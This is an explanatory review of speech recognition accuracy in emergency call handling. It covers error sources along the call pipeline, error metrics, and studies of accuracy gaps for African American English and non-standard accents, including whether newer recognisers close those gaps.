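# Speech recognition errors by dialect, accent and distress in emergency call handling

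## How an emergency call becomes text, and how errors are counted

Automatic speech recognition (ASR) is the conversion of speech into text by software called a speech recogniser. Emergency services now run recognisers on some of their telephone lines. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) listed the uses as of March 2025: live transcription, two-way translation, alerts when particular keywords come up in a call, and voice assistants that deal with callers directly. The agency presents these tools as support for call-takers, the people who answer emergency calls, in centres short of staff and money.

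Harrington, Wormald and Buckley (2026), in *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors*, put the error rate of the best speech recognisers at 20 to 30 per hundred words in 2005 and about 4.4 today. Recognisers still transcribe some speakers less accurately than others. Unfamiliar accents, emotional speech, background noise and distance from the microphone all make transcripts worse, often because the recogniser was trained on too little speech of that kind. An emergency call can combine all four, for example when a frightened caller with an unfamiliar accent shouts at a phone across a noisy room.

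To see where the errors come in, take a single call. A woman rings to report that her husband is not breathing.

### The line

Traditional narrow-band telephony carries only part of a caller's voice, from about 300 to 3,400 hertz. It samples the sound 8,000 times a second, which rules out anything above 4,000 hertz. Much of the hiss that separates an "s" from an "f" is higher than that. Newer mobile networks carry a wider band. In tests on Indian languages, *Factors affecting ASR performance* (2026) reports that recognition was nearly as accurate on wideband calls as on clean recordings, but significantly less accurate on 2G.

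Marilign, Molero and colleagues (2026), in *TeleASR-Amharic*, used software to degrade studio recordings of eight Amharic speakers to imitate Ethiopian phone lines. The best recogniser's error rate rose from 23% to 79% on the most severe version, which had heavy noise, electrical hum and short gaps in the sound. That version was deliberately extreme, and real calls are probably easier to transcribe, though still hard. Godambe, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible ASR*, tested Whisper large-v3, a widely used open recogniser from OpenAI, on customer-service calls in Indian-accented English and measured an error rate of 28.7%. They found a higher rate for customers (30.3%) than for the company's agents (27.5%), and think this is mainly because agents sit in quiet offices. In emergency calls, too, the call-taker is in the quieter place, while the caller has the information the call-taker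 needs.

Before recognition starts, the audio often passes through other software that detects when somebody is speaking or filters out noise, and words can be lost at this stage. *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026) compared live dictation systems. A Whisper recogniser behind a speech detector that discarded some of the audio lost 39% of whispered words, against about 10% for another Whisper set-up. Both were nearly perfect on normal speech, so a routine trial would not have exposed the problem. Noise filters can do similar damage. In *The Voice on the Line* (2026), which covers only six noisy phone calls, a recogniser got 220 of the callers' words right unaided and 120 with a voice-isolation filter in front of it.

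### The recogniser

Older recognisers had separate parts, including an acoustic model, which matched the sound wave to speech sounds, and a language model, which estimated which word was likely to come next. In an example from *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (Koenecke, Nam and colleagues, 2020), a language model might give "fence" a 5% chance of following "the dog jumped over the". Most modern recognisers are end-to-end, meaning that a single model, trained on huge collections of transcribed recordings, maps audio straight onto words. With either design, the output is a compromise between what the audio contained and which sentence is probable.

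Accent and dialect cause different kinds of recognition error. An accent is a way of pronouncing a language. When a speaker from West Yorkshire said "I had a bit of dessert", a recogniser produced "I had a bit of Giza". The words were standard English, but the vowels didn't match the patterns the recogniser had learned. A dialect also has its own grammar and vocabulary. "I were like" is ordinary grammar for many people in northern England, but a recogniser turned it into "I don't like", apparently because the standard-looking phrase was more probable. Many speakers have both an accent and a dialect, so both kinds of error can occur in one sentence.

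The "Giza" error comes from a 2023 study by Harrington, and the "I don't like" error comes from a later study by Harrington and colleagues, who examined transcripts of thirteen young men from Bradford and Leicester. About 10% of the transcribed content was wrong, even though the men were recorded in a quiet room with microphones round their necks. The recogniser handled place names badly. It got "Bradford" right 12 times out of 16, and one of its errors was "Brazil". This inconsistency is awkward for a call-taker who needs to know where to send an ambulance, because the recogniser may get a name right and then get it wrong a minute later. Separately, recognisers sometimes produce invented text, meaning words that nobody spoke.

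### What the later steps inherit

If the caller speaks another language, the system then translates the transcript. Next, a large language model, the kind of text-generating system behind chatbots, extracts the address and symptoms from the transcript. The result appears as a prompt on the call-taker's screen or triggers an action, such as routing the call. In a system built this way, only the speech recogniser receives the audio, and the later steps work from text that doesn't show which words the recogniser got wrong.

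A later step can sometimes correct recognition errors. Jin, Haroon and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Mobile Video Analytics for Pre-arrival Emergency Medical Services*, built a prototype for American 911 calls. A recogniser in the prototype transcribed "shortness of breath" as "shown up of breath", and a language model with extra training on such errors corrected it. On one recogniser's transcripts, the model recovered the exact symptoms 89% of the time, against 57% for GPT-4o, a general-purpose OpenAI model. The 89% is probably higher than it would be on real calls, because four volunteers read out 40 scripted conversations, and the garbled phrases used in training apparently came from the same recordings as the test.

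Still, the mechanism is believable, because "shown up of breath" makes no sense and is therefore likely to be corrected. But if the recogniser turns the woman's "not breathing" into "now breathing", the result is a sensible sentence, "My husband is now breathing". A translator will translate it accurately, and a language model will extract from it that the patient is breathing. In 26.5% of the substitutions that Harrington and colleagues examined, the wrong word or phrase likewise made sense in context and sounded like what the speaker had said, but meant something else.

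Another reason names and codes are hard to correct is that they can't be inferred from context. In *SeaAlert*, Atia, Aperstein and Apartsin (2026) added simulated radio noise to synthetic maritime distress messages, transcribed them with Whisper and passed the transcripts to a language model. In one message, the vessel "MV Ocean Voyager", call sign ABC1234, was extracted as "Diversal Ocean Voyager", call sign "ABC-134-MMS-I-123". The position and the number of people on board were extracted correctly. *Auto Review* (2025) describes the same problem in phone calls to verify benefits, where a reference number beginning "Sabrina" became one beginning "Rina". Passing several alternative transcripts to the later steps helped, presumably because the right version was sometimes among them.

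### Who can catch an error

If the software only transcribes, the call-taker also hears the caller and can check the transcript against what the caller says. This safeguard is weaker than it looks, because reading a transcript changes what people think they hear. Harrington and colleagues, three trained linguists, report a pilot study in which fewer than half of the participants corrected wrong place names and pronouns. The linguists also missed errors themselves in early rounds of checking.

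Translation errors are harder to catch because the call-taker usually cannot understand the original, so the caller would have to notice that the next question makes no sense. A human interpreter could catch the mistake, but CISA considers not needing one an advantage and says it lets call-takers process calls 70% faster.

Prompting covers keyword alerts and suggested questions. A call-taker who is listening can dismiss a false alert fairly easily. A missing alert is harder to catch because nothing on the screen shows that one should have appeared, and a call-taker who has come to rely on the prompts may listen less closely for the words that should have triggered it.

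The last job is answering calls, where a voice agent, software that holds a spoken conversation, replaces the call-taker. Only the caller can then catch a mistake, and only if the agent's reply reveals it. CISA describes such agents on administrative lines, and several American centres already use them, but people do report emergencies on those lines instead of calling the emergency number.

### Word error rate

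The standard measure of a transcript is word error rate, or WER. A person first makes a careful transcript, the reference. A program lines the recogniser's output up against it and counts the substituted words (S), the deleted words (D) and the inserted words (I), then divides by the number of words in the reference (N):

WER = (S + D + I) / N

The woman says "my husband is not breathing" and the recogniser outputs "my husband is now breathing", which means the opposite. The transcript has one substitution in five words, so WER = (1 + 0 + 0) / 5 = 0.20, or 20%.

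Another caller says "um he's he's in the uh the kitchen please hurry", and the transcript reads "he's in the kitchen please hurry". The transcript omits two fillers and two repeats from the ten words spoken, so WER = (0 + 4 + 0) / 10 = 0.40. This is twice the WER of the first transcript, although these omissions would not send anyone to the wrong room.

These two examples are invented, but clinicians' judgements of real errors support the same point. In *WER is Unaware*, Ellis, Joselowitz and colleagues (2025) asked two clinicians whether errors in patients' transcribed speech would have changed their understanding of the patient's condition. WER tracked the answers poorly, as did every other standard measure tested, although measures that compare meaning did somewhat better. The clinicians agreed on only 79% of cases before discussing them, so their judgements are a somewhat imprecise standard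 to measure against.

In *Beyond WER*, Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2026) added background noise to 272 acted consultations and left the language model that wrote the medical notes unchanged. Mild steady noise raised the word error rate (WER) by 0.71 percentage points but doubled the share of notes rated unsafe, from 13.6% to 27.2%. An AI model rated the notes against a reference that physicians had checked. In one example, a patient's "last two hours" of intense pain became "last two days". This one-word change makes an urgent case look like one that can wait, so it bears directly on triage, the decision about how urgent a call is and what help to send.

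WER is still useful because it is easy to calculate and works well enough for comparing groups of speakers on similar material. Most evidence on the accent gap (the difference in WER between a standard variety and another variety on comparable speech) relies on it. However, WER is a poor predictor of the consequences of any particular error.

### Counting the words that matter

A partial remedy is to score only a chosen list of words. *Medical Spoken Named Entity Recognition* (2024) defines keyword error rate, or KER, as

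KER = (F + M) / N

where N is now the number of keywords in the reference, F the number that the recogniser got wrong and M the number it missed. With "husband", "not" and "breathing" as the keywords, the first transcript has a KER of 1/3. With "kitchen" and "hurry" as the keywords, the second has a KER of 0. The harmful transcript now scores worse, as it should.

One reason to count errors in medical terms separately is that these terms are too rare to affect WER much. They make up 2.70% of the words in one set of mock consultations, according to *MedWER* (2026), so a recogniser could replace every one of them with a wrong word and its WER would rise by less than three percentage points.

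Addresses show the same weakness. *VoiceCodeBench* (Baumgartner, Tai and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 recognisers on values that have to be exactly right. When people read postal addresses aloud in a deliberate dictation style, the median recogniser recovered 55% of them and the best 77.5%. The recogniser with the lowest WER ranked twelfth on exact values overall. However, the agreement between the two rankings depends on the scoring. It was much closer in an earlier version of the benchmark, which tested fewer systems and computed WER more strictly (a rank correlation of −0.73, against −0.28 now, where −1 would be perfect agreement).

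KER also misses some errors. It counts only words on a chosen list, so if "not" isn't on the list, a transcript that turns "not breathing" into "now breathing" scores a perfect 0. The formula ignores insertions too, so adding the word "gun" to a call about a fall doesn't raise the score. *Contextual Earnings-22* (2026) addresses this by reporting recall and precision. Recall is the share of spoken keywords that the transcript gets right. Precision is the share of keywords in the transcript that the speaker really said at that point, so the added "gun" would lower it.

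### Confidence scores

All of these measures need a human transcript for comparison, so none is available during the call. The software can, however, supply a live confidence score, which is its own estimate, from 0 to 1, of how likely its transcript is to be right. A centre could flag anything below a threshold or send it to a person. This works only if the scores are calibrated, meaning that about nine in ten of the words scored 0.9 are correct.

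Later steps in the chain also produce confidence scores, but these apply to each step's own output, not to the transcript. Atia and colleagues had two classifiers sort the distress messages by severity. On the noisiest transcript of the Ocean Voyager's message, a simple word-counting classifier changed its label from "Urgency" to "Routine", with a confidence of only 0.39. A stronger classifier kept the correct label, with a confidence of 0.92. Over the whole test at that noise level, confidence and actual accuracy differed by about 0.24 on average for the word-counting classifier and 0.07 for the stronger one, so the stronger one's scores are more reliable. But its 0.92 applies only to the severity label and doesn't indicate that a digit is missing from the call sign.

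## The 2020 audit of Black and white American speakers, and its successors

African American English is a dialect with its own pronunciations and grammar. Many Black Americans speak it, some in nearly every sentence and others hardly at all. In 2020 Koenecke and colleagues published an audit of how accurately commercial recognisers transcribed it. Later researchers have mostly confirmed a gap in accuracy between Black and white speakers. They disagree more about its cause, which matters for fixing it.

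### Five recognisers and 115 speakers

The recordings came from two collections of interviews. The Black speakers lived in Washington, DC, in Rochester, New York, and in Princeville, a small rural community in North Carolina. Their interviews are part of the Corpus of Regional African American Language (CORAAL), a public collection that several later studies also use. The white speakers lived in Sacramento, California, and in the state's rural Humboldt County. Koenecke and colleagues cut out clips of 5 to 50 seconds in which only the interviewee spoke, and matched the two sets by speakers' age and gender and by clip length. That left 2,141 clips from 73 Black speakers and 2,141 from 42 white speakers, 19.8 hours in all. The researchers ran the clips through recognisers from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft. The tests took place in spring 2019, according to Stanford News' *Stanford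 researchers find that automated speech recognition is more likely to misinterpret*.

The average WER was 0.35 for Black speakers and 0.19 for white speakers. All five recognisers had nearly twice the error rate for Black speakers as for white speakers. Microsoft's was the most accurate (0.27 against 0.15) and Apple's the least (0.45 against 0.23). Black men had the highest rate, 0.41, compared with 0.30 for Black women. The gap between white men and white women was smaller, at 0.21 and 0.17.

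These averages understate the problem for anyone using the transcripts. A call-taker can often understand a transcript with one wrong word in five, but one with half the words wrong is of little use. By that standard, 23% of the clips from Black speakers were unusable, compared with 1.6% of those from white speakers.

Error rates also varied among Black speakers. The median was 0.38 in Princeville, 0.31 in Washington and 0.20 in Rochester, where it was close to the medians for white speakers in Sacramento (0.18) and Humboldt (0.15). A linguist listened to 50 clips from each of the three Black communities and calculated dialect density, the number of features of African American English divided by the number of words. A 13-word sentence from Princeville that ended "but it done changed name" had five features, for a density of 5/13, or 0.38. Average density was 0.19 in Princeville, 0.088 in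 Washington and 0.047 in Rochester, the same order as the error rates. Men also had a higher density than women. The errors therefore seem to be related to the dialect, and a Black caller who uses few of its features may be transcribed about as well as a white caller.

### Why the researchers blamed the acoustic models

A recogniser might do worse with African American English because it lacks the words, because it assigns the grammar a low probability, or because the sounds don't match those in its training data. Koenecke and colleagues tried to rule out these explanations one at a time.

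The researchers checked each recogniser's vocabulary by listing every word it had produced in the test and counting how many of the speakers' words were on the list. Google's list covered at least 98.7% of the words from Black speakers and 98.6% of those from white speakers, so missing words could not explain the gap.

For grammar they needed a measure of how predictable the speakers' sentences were. Perplexity is the standard one:

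perplexity = exp( −(1/(N − 1)) × Σ log P(word i | all the words before it) )

where N is the number of words, P is the probability that a language model gives to each word, and the sum runs from the second word to the last. A perplexity of 20 means, roughly, that the model is as uncertain as if it had to choose among 20 equally likely words each time. The companies' own language models were secret, so the researchers used three public ones as stand-ins. All three gave lower perplexity to the Black speakers' words. With GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, the figures were 45 for Black speakers and 55 for white speakers. On wording alone, then, the Black speakers should have been slightly easier to transcribe, perhaps because they used fewer different words.

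To test the remaining explanation, differences in how the speakers sounded, the researchers searched the interviews for short phrases that a Black speaker and a white speaker of the same gender and similar age had both said word for word, such as "and my mother was a". They found 206 matched pairs. Microsoft's error rate on these was 0.13 for Black speakers and 0.07 for white speakers, and Apple's was 0.28 against 0.12. Google's gap was the smallest in relative terms, at 0.17 against 0.11. Since the words were identical, Koenecke and colleagues concluded that the problem was mainly in the acoustic models and that the companies had probably trained them on too little audio from Black speakers.

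The phrase test is good evidence that something in the audio raises the error rate even when the wording is fixed. It is much weaker evidence that grammar doesn't matter. Phrases that people from both groups happened to say in exactly the same words will seldom contain grammar that only one group uses, so the test removes most of the effect it would need to measure. The average gap across the five recognisers was also smaller in absolute terms on the matched phrases, at about 10 percentage points compared with 16 on the full clips, although short, common phrases may be easier for everyone.

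The perplexity test has a similar weakness. The hand-coded clips averaged 47 words, with about 3.5 features of pronunciation but only 0.5 features of grammar, so averaging would nearly hide any effect of grammar. The effect is clear in single sentences that leave out "is" or "are", as speakers of African American English can do. GPT-2's perplexity was 305 for "he a pastor", compared with 67 for "he's a pastor", and 570 for "where they from", compared with 20 when "are" was included.

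### Tying errors to particular sounds

If pronunciation is the main cause, it should be possible to identify the sounds responsible. Scott, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems*, tried to do this with 16 people from the Pacific Northwest, four from each of four groups: African American, white, ChicanX (Mexican American) and Yakama, a Native American people of Washington State. Everyone read words from a list, each in the frame "write ___ today". Because region, recording conditions, topic and grammar were the same for all speakers, this design removes several of the doubts about the 2020 audit.

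| Speakers | Amazon | Apple | Google | IBM | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 7% | 14% | 16% | 21% | 15% |
| African American | 9% | 24% | 26% | 21% | 20% |
| Yakama | 12% | 24% | 23% | 23% | 21% |
| ChicanX | 13% | 24% | 21% | 35% | 23% |

On average, the African American speakers had a third more errors than the white speakers, a smaller gap than in 2020. IBM's recogniser showed no gap between these two groups, but its error rate for the ChicanX speakers was far higher. Each group had only four people, so one unusual voice can noticeably change a group's error rate.

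To connect the errors to sounds, Scott and colleagues devised a phonetic error rate, or PER. Linguists had already written down the sounds that each speaker actually made. For every word in the recogniser's output, a program looked up the standard pronunciation in a dictionary adapted to the region. It then lined up the two strings of sounds and counted the differences in the same way as WER, but with sounds in place of words:

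PER = (substituted + deleted + inserted sounds) / sounds spoken

Some Americans pronounce "caught" and "cot" with different vowels. If one of them says "caught" and the recogniser outputs "cot", WER counts the whole word as wrong, while PER counts one wrong sound out of three and shows that it was the vowel. Finally, the researchers checked whether errors coincided with any of eleven features that vary between the groups, including the vowel in "caught", the merging of "pin" and "pen", and the shortening of "test" to "tes'".

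Scott and colleagues conclude that the vowels of "caught" and "pin" drive much of the disparity for African American speakers, but their counts don't support this. Apple's recogniser made 1,854 errors on the African American speakers' words, of which six coincided with the "caught" vowel, four with the "pin" merger and three with a shortened ending. It made 1,218 errors on the white speakers' words, of which ten coincided with the same three features. That difference of three can't explain a gap of more than 600 errors. PER was also 42% to 54% lower than WER, which Scott and colleagues take as a sign that the errors are phonetic. But PER gives partial credit for near misses, so it will nearly always be lower. The WER itself is better evidence that pronunciation matters, since people reading out a list have no chance to use different grammar.

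Mojarad and Tang (2025), in *Automatic Speech Recognition of African American English*, compared utterances within a group of 68 Black residents of Washington, interviewed in 1968 and 1969, rather than comparing Black and white speakers. They examined two features: consonant cluster reduction, in which the speaker drops the second of two consonants at the end of a word, so that "cold" becomes "col'", and the use of "-in" for "-ing". Software matched the audio of each word to the closer of its two pronunciations. The researchers then estimated how much the pronunciation affected the WER of the whole utterance, allowing for age, gender and the particular word and speaker.

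The effects were statistically reliable but small. With wav2vec 2.0, an open recogniser from Meta, a reduced cluster raised WER by 2.6 percentage points and "-in" raised it by 4. An increase of 2.6 points adds about one error for every four ten-word utterances. Age had a far larger effect, with much higher error rates for teenagers than for people in their twenties.

Few of the errors came from confusing a shortened word with another word one sound away, although shortening a word gives it more of these near neighbours. "Tes'", for example, has 21, including "guess" and "ten". Near neighbours made up only 7.9% of the errors on the words studied, and 3.3% when Mojarad and Tang added a separate language model. They had trained that model on transcripts of the same interviews, which must have helped it.

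Another reason reduced clusters can't explain much of a racial gap by themselves is that white speakers reduce them too. *Layer-wise Probing of wav2vec 2.0 and Whisper for Consonant Cluster Reduction* (2026) treats cluster reduction as common to English dialects, which differ in where they apply it. In the Pacific Northwest recordings, the white speakers averaged slightly more reduced clusters than the African American ones. Even with other sounds included, Wassink and colleagues could attribute at most 20% of recognition errors to known dialect sounds in an earlier study of the region, which Mojarad and Tang cite.

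### The case for grammar

The first strong evidence that grammar affects recognition accuracy was published the same year as the audit. In African American English, "I be in my office by 7:30" means the speaker is usually there by then. Linguists call this use habitual "be". Martin and Tang (2020), in *Understanding Racial Disparities in Automatic Speech Recognition*, collected 376 examples of it from CORAAL, along with 2,974 ordinary uses such as "they might be in the house". The word sounds the same in both uses, so a difference in accuracy suggests that the surrounding sentence is the cause.

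Given one utterance at a time, Google's recogniser got 72% of the ordinary uses of "be" right and 33% of the habitual ones. DeepSpeech, an open recogniser, got 39% and 8% right. The gap remained after Martin and Tang controlled for background noise, speed of speech and the amount of surrounding context. Google's error rate was also higher for words before habitual "be" (55%) than for words before ordinary "be" (37%), though with similar controls this difference appeared in some tests and not in others. A likely error is to transcribe a habitual "be" as "I'll be in my office by 7:30", which turns a habit into a plan. A call-taker would want to know that a caller who says her father "be passing out" is describing something that keeps happening.

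Six years later, *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English* (Mojarad and Tang, 2026) directly compared a feature of grammar with one of pronunciation. It used 10,036 utterances from 223 speakers across CORAAL and five freely available recognisers, ranging from an older design with separate acoustic and language models to the smallest English version of Whisper. WER was 9.7 to 13.6 points higher in utterances where the speaker left out "is" or "are", as in "she happy", than in those where the speaker said the verb. A reduced consonant cluster added at most 3.2 points, and for four of the five recognisers this difference disappeared in stricter analyses. Mojarad and Tang found no good evidence that the two features together raised WER by more than the sum of their separate effects.

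Taken at face value, this reverses the 2020 explanation. Some caution is in order, however, because the comparison favours grammar in several ways.

 

The labels for pronunciation are much less reliable than those for grammar. CORAAL's transcribers wrote down missing verbs as spoken, but software labelled each cluster as reduced or full. When two people checked a sample by ear, they agreed with each other only 60% of the time. The software's labels matched one person's 64% of the time and the other's 41%. Mislabelled words make the two groups look more alike, so the true effect of a reduced cluster is probably larger than the measured one. Even with these errors, the effect is clearer for single words, where the odds of an exact transcription were 1.2 to 2.2 times as high when the speaker pronounced the full cluster. An error could matter a great deal if the word is "west" in an address.

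Recording quality also varies across the parts of CORAAL, and the sentences with the verb came from a different mix of parts than the sentences without it. Mojarad and Tang acknowledge that this may account for part of the effect. In utterances that also contained a word ending in a consonant cluster, the missing verb added only 3 to 9 points.

Some of the added errors may also be harmless. If a caller says "he not breathing" and the recogniser outputs "he is not breathing", that is one insertion in three words, a WER of 33%, but the call-taker loses no information. Mojarad and Tang did not examine what the recognisers produced where the word was missing, so they can't say how often this happened. Such insertions can't explain all the added errors, because words elsewhere in the same utterance were also less likely to be right.

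In the clips that the linguist coded for the 2020 audit, features of pronunciation were about seven times as common as features of grammar. A missing verb may cause more errors each time it occurs than a feature of pronunciation does, but still account for less of the overall gap. Koenecke and colleagues seem to have been right about the importance of pronunciation but wrong to set grammar aside.

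### Cassette tapes, regions and topics

All of this assumes that the recordings were comparable, but some were not. The Princeville interviews, which had the highest error rates in 2020, were recorded on cassette tape, while the other four sites used digital recorders. Koenecke and colleagues noted this difference and thought it unlikely to affect their main results.

Li, Cohen and Pakhomov (2024) were less sure in *Reexamining Racial Disparities in Automatic Speech Recognition Performance*. They found that Whisper large-v2 had an error rate of 56% on utterances from Princeville, about double its rate at two sites in Georgia. They then tested it on 316 utterances from a documentary film in which Princeville residents give similar interviews, recorded with professional equipment. The error rate was 29%.

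This suggests that the tape caused roughly half of the Princeville errors, but the film is an imperfect control. People may speak more carefully for a camera, and film-makers tend to keep the clearest moments. A version of Whisper with extra training on CORAAL did better on the interviews but, for unexplained reasons, had an error rate of 82% on the film. Princeville's dialect is also different. When Li and colleagues trained language models on transcripts from the other sites, the wording from Princeville was generally the hardest to predict. Because the most distinctive dialect and the worst recordings came from the same place, their effects are hard to separate.

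The gap found in the 2020 audit does not come only from Princeville's cassette recordings. Washington's median error rate of 0.31 is still well above the 0.15 and 0.18 of the two Californian sites, and all three used digital recordings. Rochester's 0.20 is only slightly above the Californian rates. The tapes do cast doubt on the size of the average gap and on how steeply errors rise with dialect density, since Princeville had the highest density too. They also weaken the test on identical phrases, because a phrase is harder to recognise on a noisy cassette than on a clean recording.

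Region could also explain part of the gap, because all the Black speakers in the audit lived in the East and all the white speakers in California. The Pacific Northwest study, which drew its speakers from a single region, still finds a gap on average, but it has only 16 speakers. Topic probably matters less. If the Black speakers had been discussing subjects with harder vocabulary, the vocabulary and perplexity tests should have revealed it.

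Each design therefore addresses only part of the question. Word lists and matched phrases isolate the effect of the audio but exclude dialect grammar. Comparisons within CORAAL can measure the effect of grammar, but they include no white speakers and the recordings are uneven. To measure how much each factor contributes to the gap, researchers would need data that none of these studies has, in which Black and white people from the same city talk freely about the same things into the same microphones and every dialect feature is marked.

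### Which of the 2020 figures still hold

The error rates of 0.35 and 0.19, and the figures of 23% and 1.6% for unusable clips, describe products from spring 2019. Li and colleagues measured an average error rate of about 22% for Whisper large-v2 on complete CORAAL interviews, and OpenAI reported 19.6%. These figures include the interviewers' speech and don't come from a rerun of the matched test, but they suggest that a good recent recogniser would have an error rate below 35% on this kind of material.

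"Twice as many errors" is out of date as a general rule. In the Pacific Northwest tests, the average ratio was 1.3 to 1, and it varied widely between companies. Those tests are also ageing, since they date from 2022, although Scott and colleagues did not present them at a conference until May 2026.

Later studies have also found a gap. Metzger and colleagues, cited by Mojarad and Tang, compared sixteen recognisers released between 2021 and 2025 and found that the gap between mainstream American English and minority accents was not reliably shrinking. In Mojarad and Tang's comparison, larger or better-trained models made fewer errors overall, but the extra errors associated with a missing verb or a reduced consonant cluster did not consistently decrease. The 2020 audit's explanation, that training data was missing, also has some support. *Improving Speech Recognition for African American English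 With Audio Classification* (2023) reports that extra training on audio selected for the dialect cut one recogniser's relative disparity by 38.9%.

### Patients talking to nurses

Interviews about everyday life are very different from emergency calls. Of these audits, the closest to medical call-taking is *Decoding disparities* (Zolnoori, Vergez and colleagues, 2024), which recorded nurses visiting patients at home in New York. The patients were 68 years old on average and described their symptoms and recent health in their own words. Patients and nurses wore small microphones, so the sound was probably better than on a phone line.

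Amazon's general recogniser had a median error rate of 50% on the Black patients' utterances and 33% on the white patients'. Its medical version, trained on clinical vocabulary, did slightly worse with both groups, at 54% and 37%. Whisper large-v3 had rates of 75% and 72%, a difference that could easily be chance. Its transcripts were close to useless for both groups, so the small gap is not a reason to prefer it. These error rates are also far higher than Whisper's on CORAAL, which suggests that something in the set-up, such as the separate software that identified who was speaking, contributed to the errors.

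Zolnoori and colleagues recorded 35 Black and white patients but calculated error rates from 860 utterances by just ten of them, five in each group, whose recordings were long and fairly quiet. Their statistical test compares utterances, and one person's utterances tend to be similar, so the evidence for a racial gap is weaker than the reported significance suggests. One or two patients with unclear speech could account for much of the gap. Still, the 17-point gap with both Amazon systems is in line with the larger audits.

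For emergency calls, the result on short utterances may be more important. The average error rate of Amazon's general recogniser was 37% for utterances of more than 11 words and 86% for those of fewer than five. Zolnoori and colleagues attributed the higher rate mainly to the software assigning the patient's words to the nurse, often when the two spoke quickly or over each other. An emergency centre that records the caller and the call-taker on separate channels should avoid many of these errors. The general recogniser also got 28 of 52 everyday names wrong, including "Sandy" and "Pennsylvania", and its error rate on names was higher for white patients.

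*Assessing the Reliability, Accuracy, and Relevance of Artificial Intelligence Speech Recognition* (2026), a review of clinical studies, reports that Google and Amazon systems misrecognised sounds such as "mm-hm" and "uh-uh" more than 90% of the time, usually by dropping or distorting them. A caller asked whether the patient is breathing may well answer "uh-uh", and if the system drops the sound, the transcript would show a question with no reply.

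## Sixteen speech recognisers from 2021 to 2025: whether the accent gap is closing

An audit of one year's recognisers can't show whether later ones serve speakers more equally. If the accent gap closes by itself as models and their training data grow, an emergency centre that is unhappy with its recogniser could simply wait for a better one. *Connecting the Dots* (Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the gap closes this way by running 16 recognisers on the same recordings. The oldest was Mozilla's DeepSpeech, from October 2021, and the newest was Meta's Omnilingual, from November 2025. The others included three versions of Whisper and systems from Microsoft, Google, NVIDIA, Alibaba and Carnegie Mellon University.

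The researchers started from 39 collections of accented speech and kept four. Many of the others lacked accent labels or had no standard-accent speakers for comparison, and the researchers also avoided collections that the recognisers' developers had used in their own published tests. They split two of the four into parts, making eight datasets in total. Most of the speakers had learned English as a second language, but one dataset covers regional accents of Britain and Ireland.

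### The measure and the trend

For each dataset, Metzger and colleagues found the accent with the highest average WER and compared it with the standard accent:

gap = WER of the worst-served accent − WER of the standard accent

The standard was mainstream American English in seven datasets and southern British English in the eighth. If a recogniser's WER is 5% for Americans and 17% for Vietnamese speakers, the worst-served group, its gap is 12 percentage points, whatever its WER for the other accents.

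Averaged over the 16 recognisers, the gap ranged from 9 points, for Irish speakers compared with southern English ones, to 26 points, for Vietnamese speakers compared with Americans reading from *The Little Prince*.

The researchers calculated a rank correlation between the recognisers' release dates and their accent gaps, where −1 would mean that the gap shrank with every release. The correlation was −0.75 on the British and Irish dataset and −0.60 on L2-Arctic, in which students read sentences aloud. The other six datasets showed no statistically significant decline.

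The gap narrowed on only two datasets, and it did not close on either. On L2-Arctic, the recogniser that did best with Vietnamese speakers still had a gap of 10 points. On the British and Irish dataset, the gap widened again with each of the latest releases, and Omnilingual's gap equalled the four-year average of 9.2 points.

The six datasets without a significant trend don't show that the accent gap is staying the same. With only 16 recognisers, a correlation has to be stronger than about −0.5 to count as significant, so the test could easily miss a moderate decline in the gap. Even so, the study gives good reason not to rely on the gap closing.

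### Why a newer recogniser can be worse for some accents

Some recognisers did worse than earlier ones. Metzger and colleagues took every pair in which the later recogniser had the higher WER and averaged the increases. On one set of short sentences, the average increase was 14.1 points for speakers of Nkore, a Ugandan language, and 2.7 points for Americans. The worst-served accent had the larger average increase on all eight datasets, and the difference was statistically significant on six.

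Their explanation is that developers seldom test for accent differences. The developers' technical reports contained 61 evaluations on English test sets, and only 12 took any account of accent diversity. The reports for Microsoft's WavLM and for Meta's MMS and Omnilingual had none of the 12. The evaluations always included mainstream American English, so a developer would notice a loss of accuracy on it before release, while a similar loss on Nkore-accented English could go unnoticed.

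An average score can also hide how well a recogniser handles the accents that a test set includes. VoxPopuli, a collection of European speech, has 29 hours of accented English among 1,800 transcribed hours, so even a large change in accuracy on those 29 hours would barely affect the overall score. Other accents have had no suitable test set. *A Nepali-Accented English Evaluation Dataset for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2026) introduced recordings of 57 speakers because existing collections left out Nepali accents or, in one case, represented them with speakers from India.

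This explanation is plausible, but the study doesn't test it directly. Even if a new recogniser got worse for every accent in the same proportion, accents with high error rates would show larger increases in percentage points. If errors doubled, a WER of 3% would rise by 3 points and one of 15% by 15. Publishing accent tests also doesn't guarantee that a recogniser will handle every accent well. Three of the nine evaluations for NVIDIA's Canary-Qwen considered accents, yet its WER for Nkore speakers reading *The Little Prince* was 10.1 points higher than that of a Whisper model from 2022. Canary-Qwen transcribed "draw me a sheep" as "turn me a say". Companies may also run accent tests that they don't report.

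### How far the result applies to emergency calls

The largest setback in the study was an increase of 65 points for Nkore speakers between Whisper large-v2 and MMS. In one example, MMS transcribed a Vietnamese speaker's "have dinner engagements" as "hapdiner engagements". But Meta built MMS to cover more than 1,000 languages, and itself reported that Whisper was better on some standard tests, so an emergency centre choosing a recogniser for English calls would have had no reason to replace Whisper with MMS. Omnilingual is similarly broad, covering over 1,600 languages, and because it is the latest of the sixteen, it strongly affects how the trend appears to end. A comparison limited to leading English recognisers might show steadier progress. However, the rebound on British and Irish speech began with earlier releases, including Google's commercial Chirp 3, so Omnilingual can't be the only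 cause.

The recordings also differ from emergency calls. In seven of the eight datasets, people read aloud, which removes most of the hesitation and dialect grammar of ordinary speech. In the eighth, 22 L2-Arctic speakers describe a picture story. That dataset had no American speaker for comparison, so Metzger and colleagues added a recording of one of themselves. The gap of about 20 points that they report for unscripted speech is therefore based on a comparison with one American speaker.

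Measuring the gap by the worst-served accent makes it larger still. One collection has 102 second-language speakers with 21 first languages, or about five speakers per language. With so few, one or two people who are hard to transcribe can make their accent the worst-served, and picking the highest of many uncertain average error rates tends to exaggerate the gap. The Irish figures come from just 50 recordings, all of men. An emergency service needs to know about its worst-served callers because it can't turn them away, but this measure is a poor guide to how well recognisers handle a typical accent.

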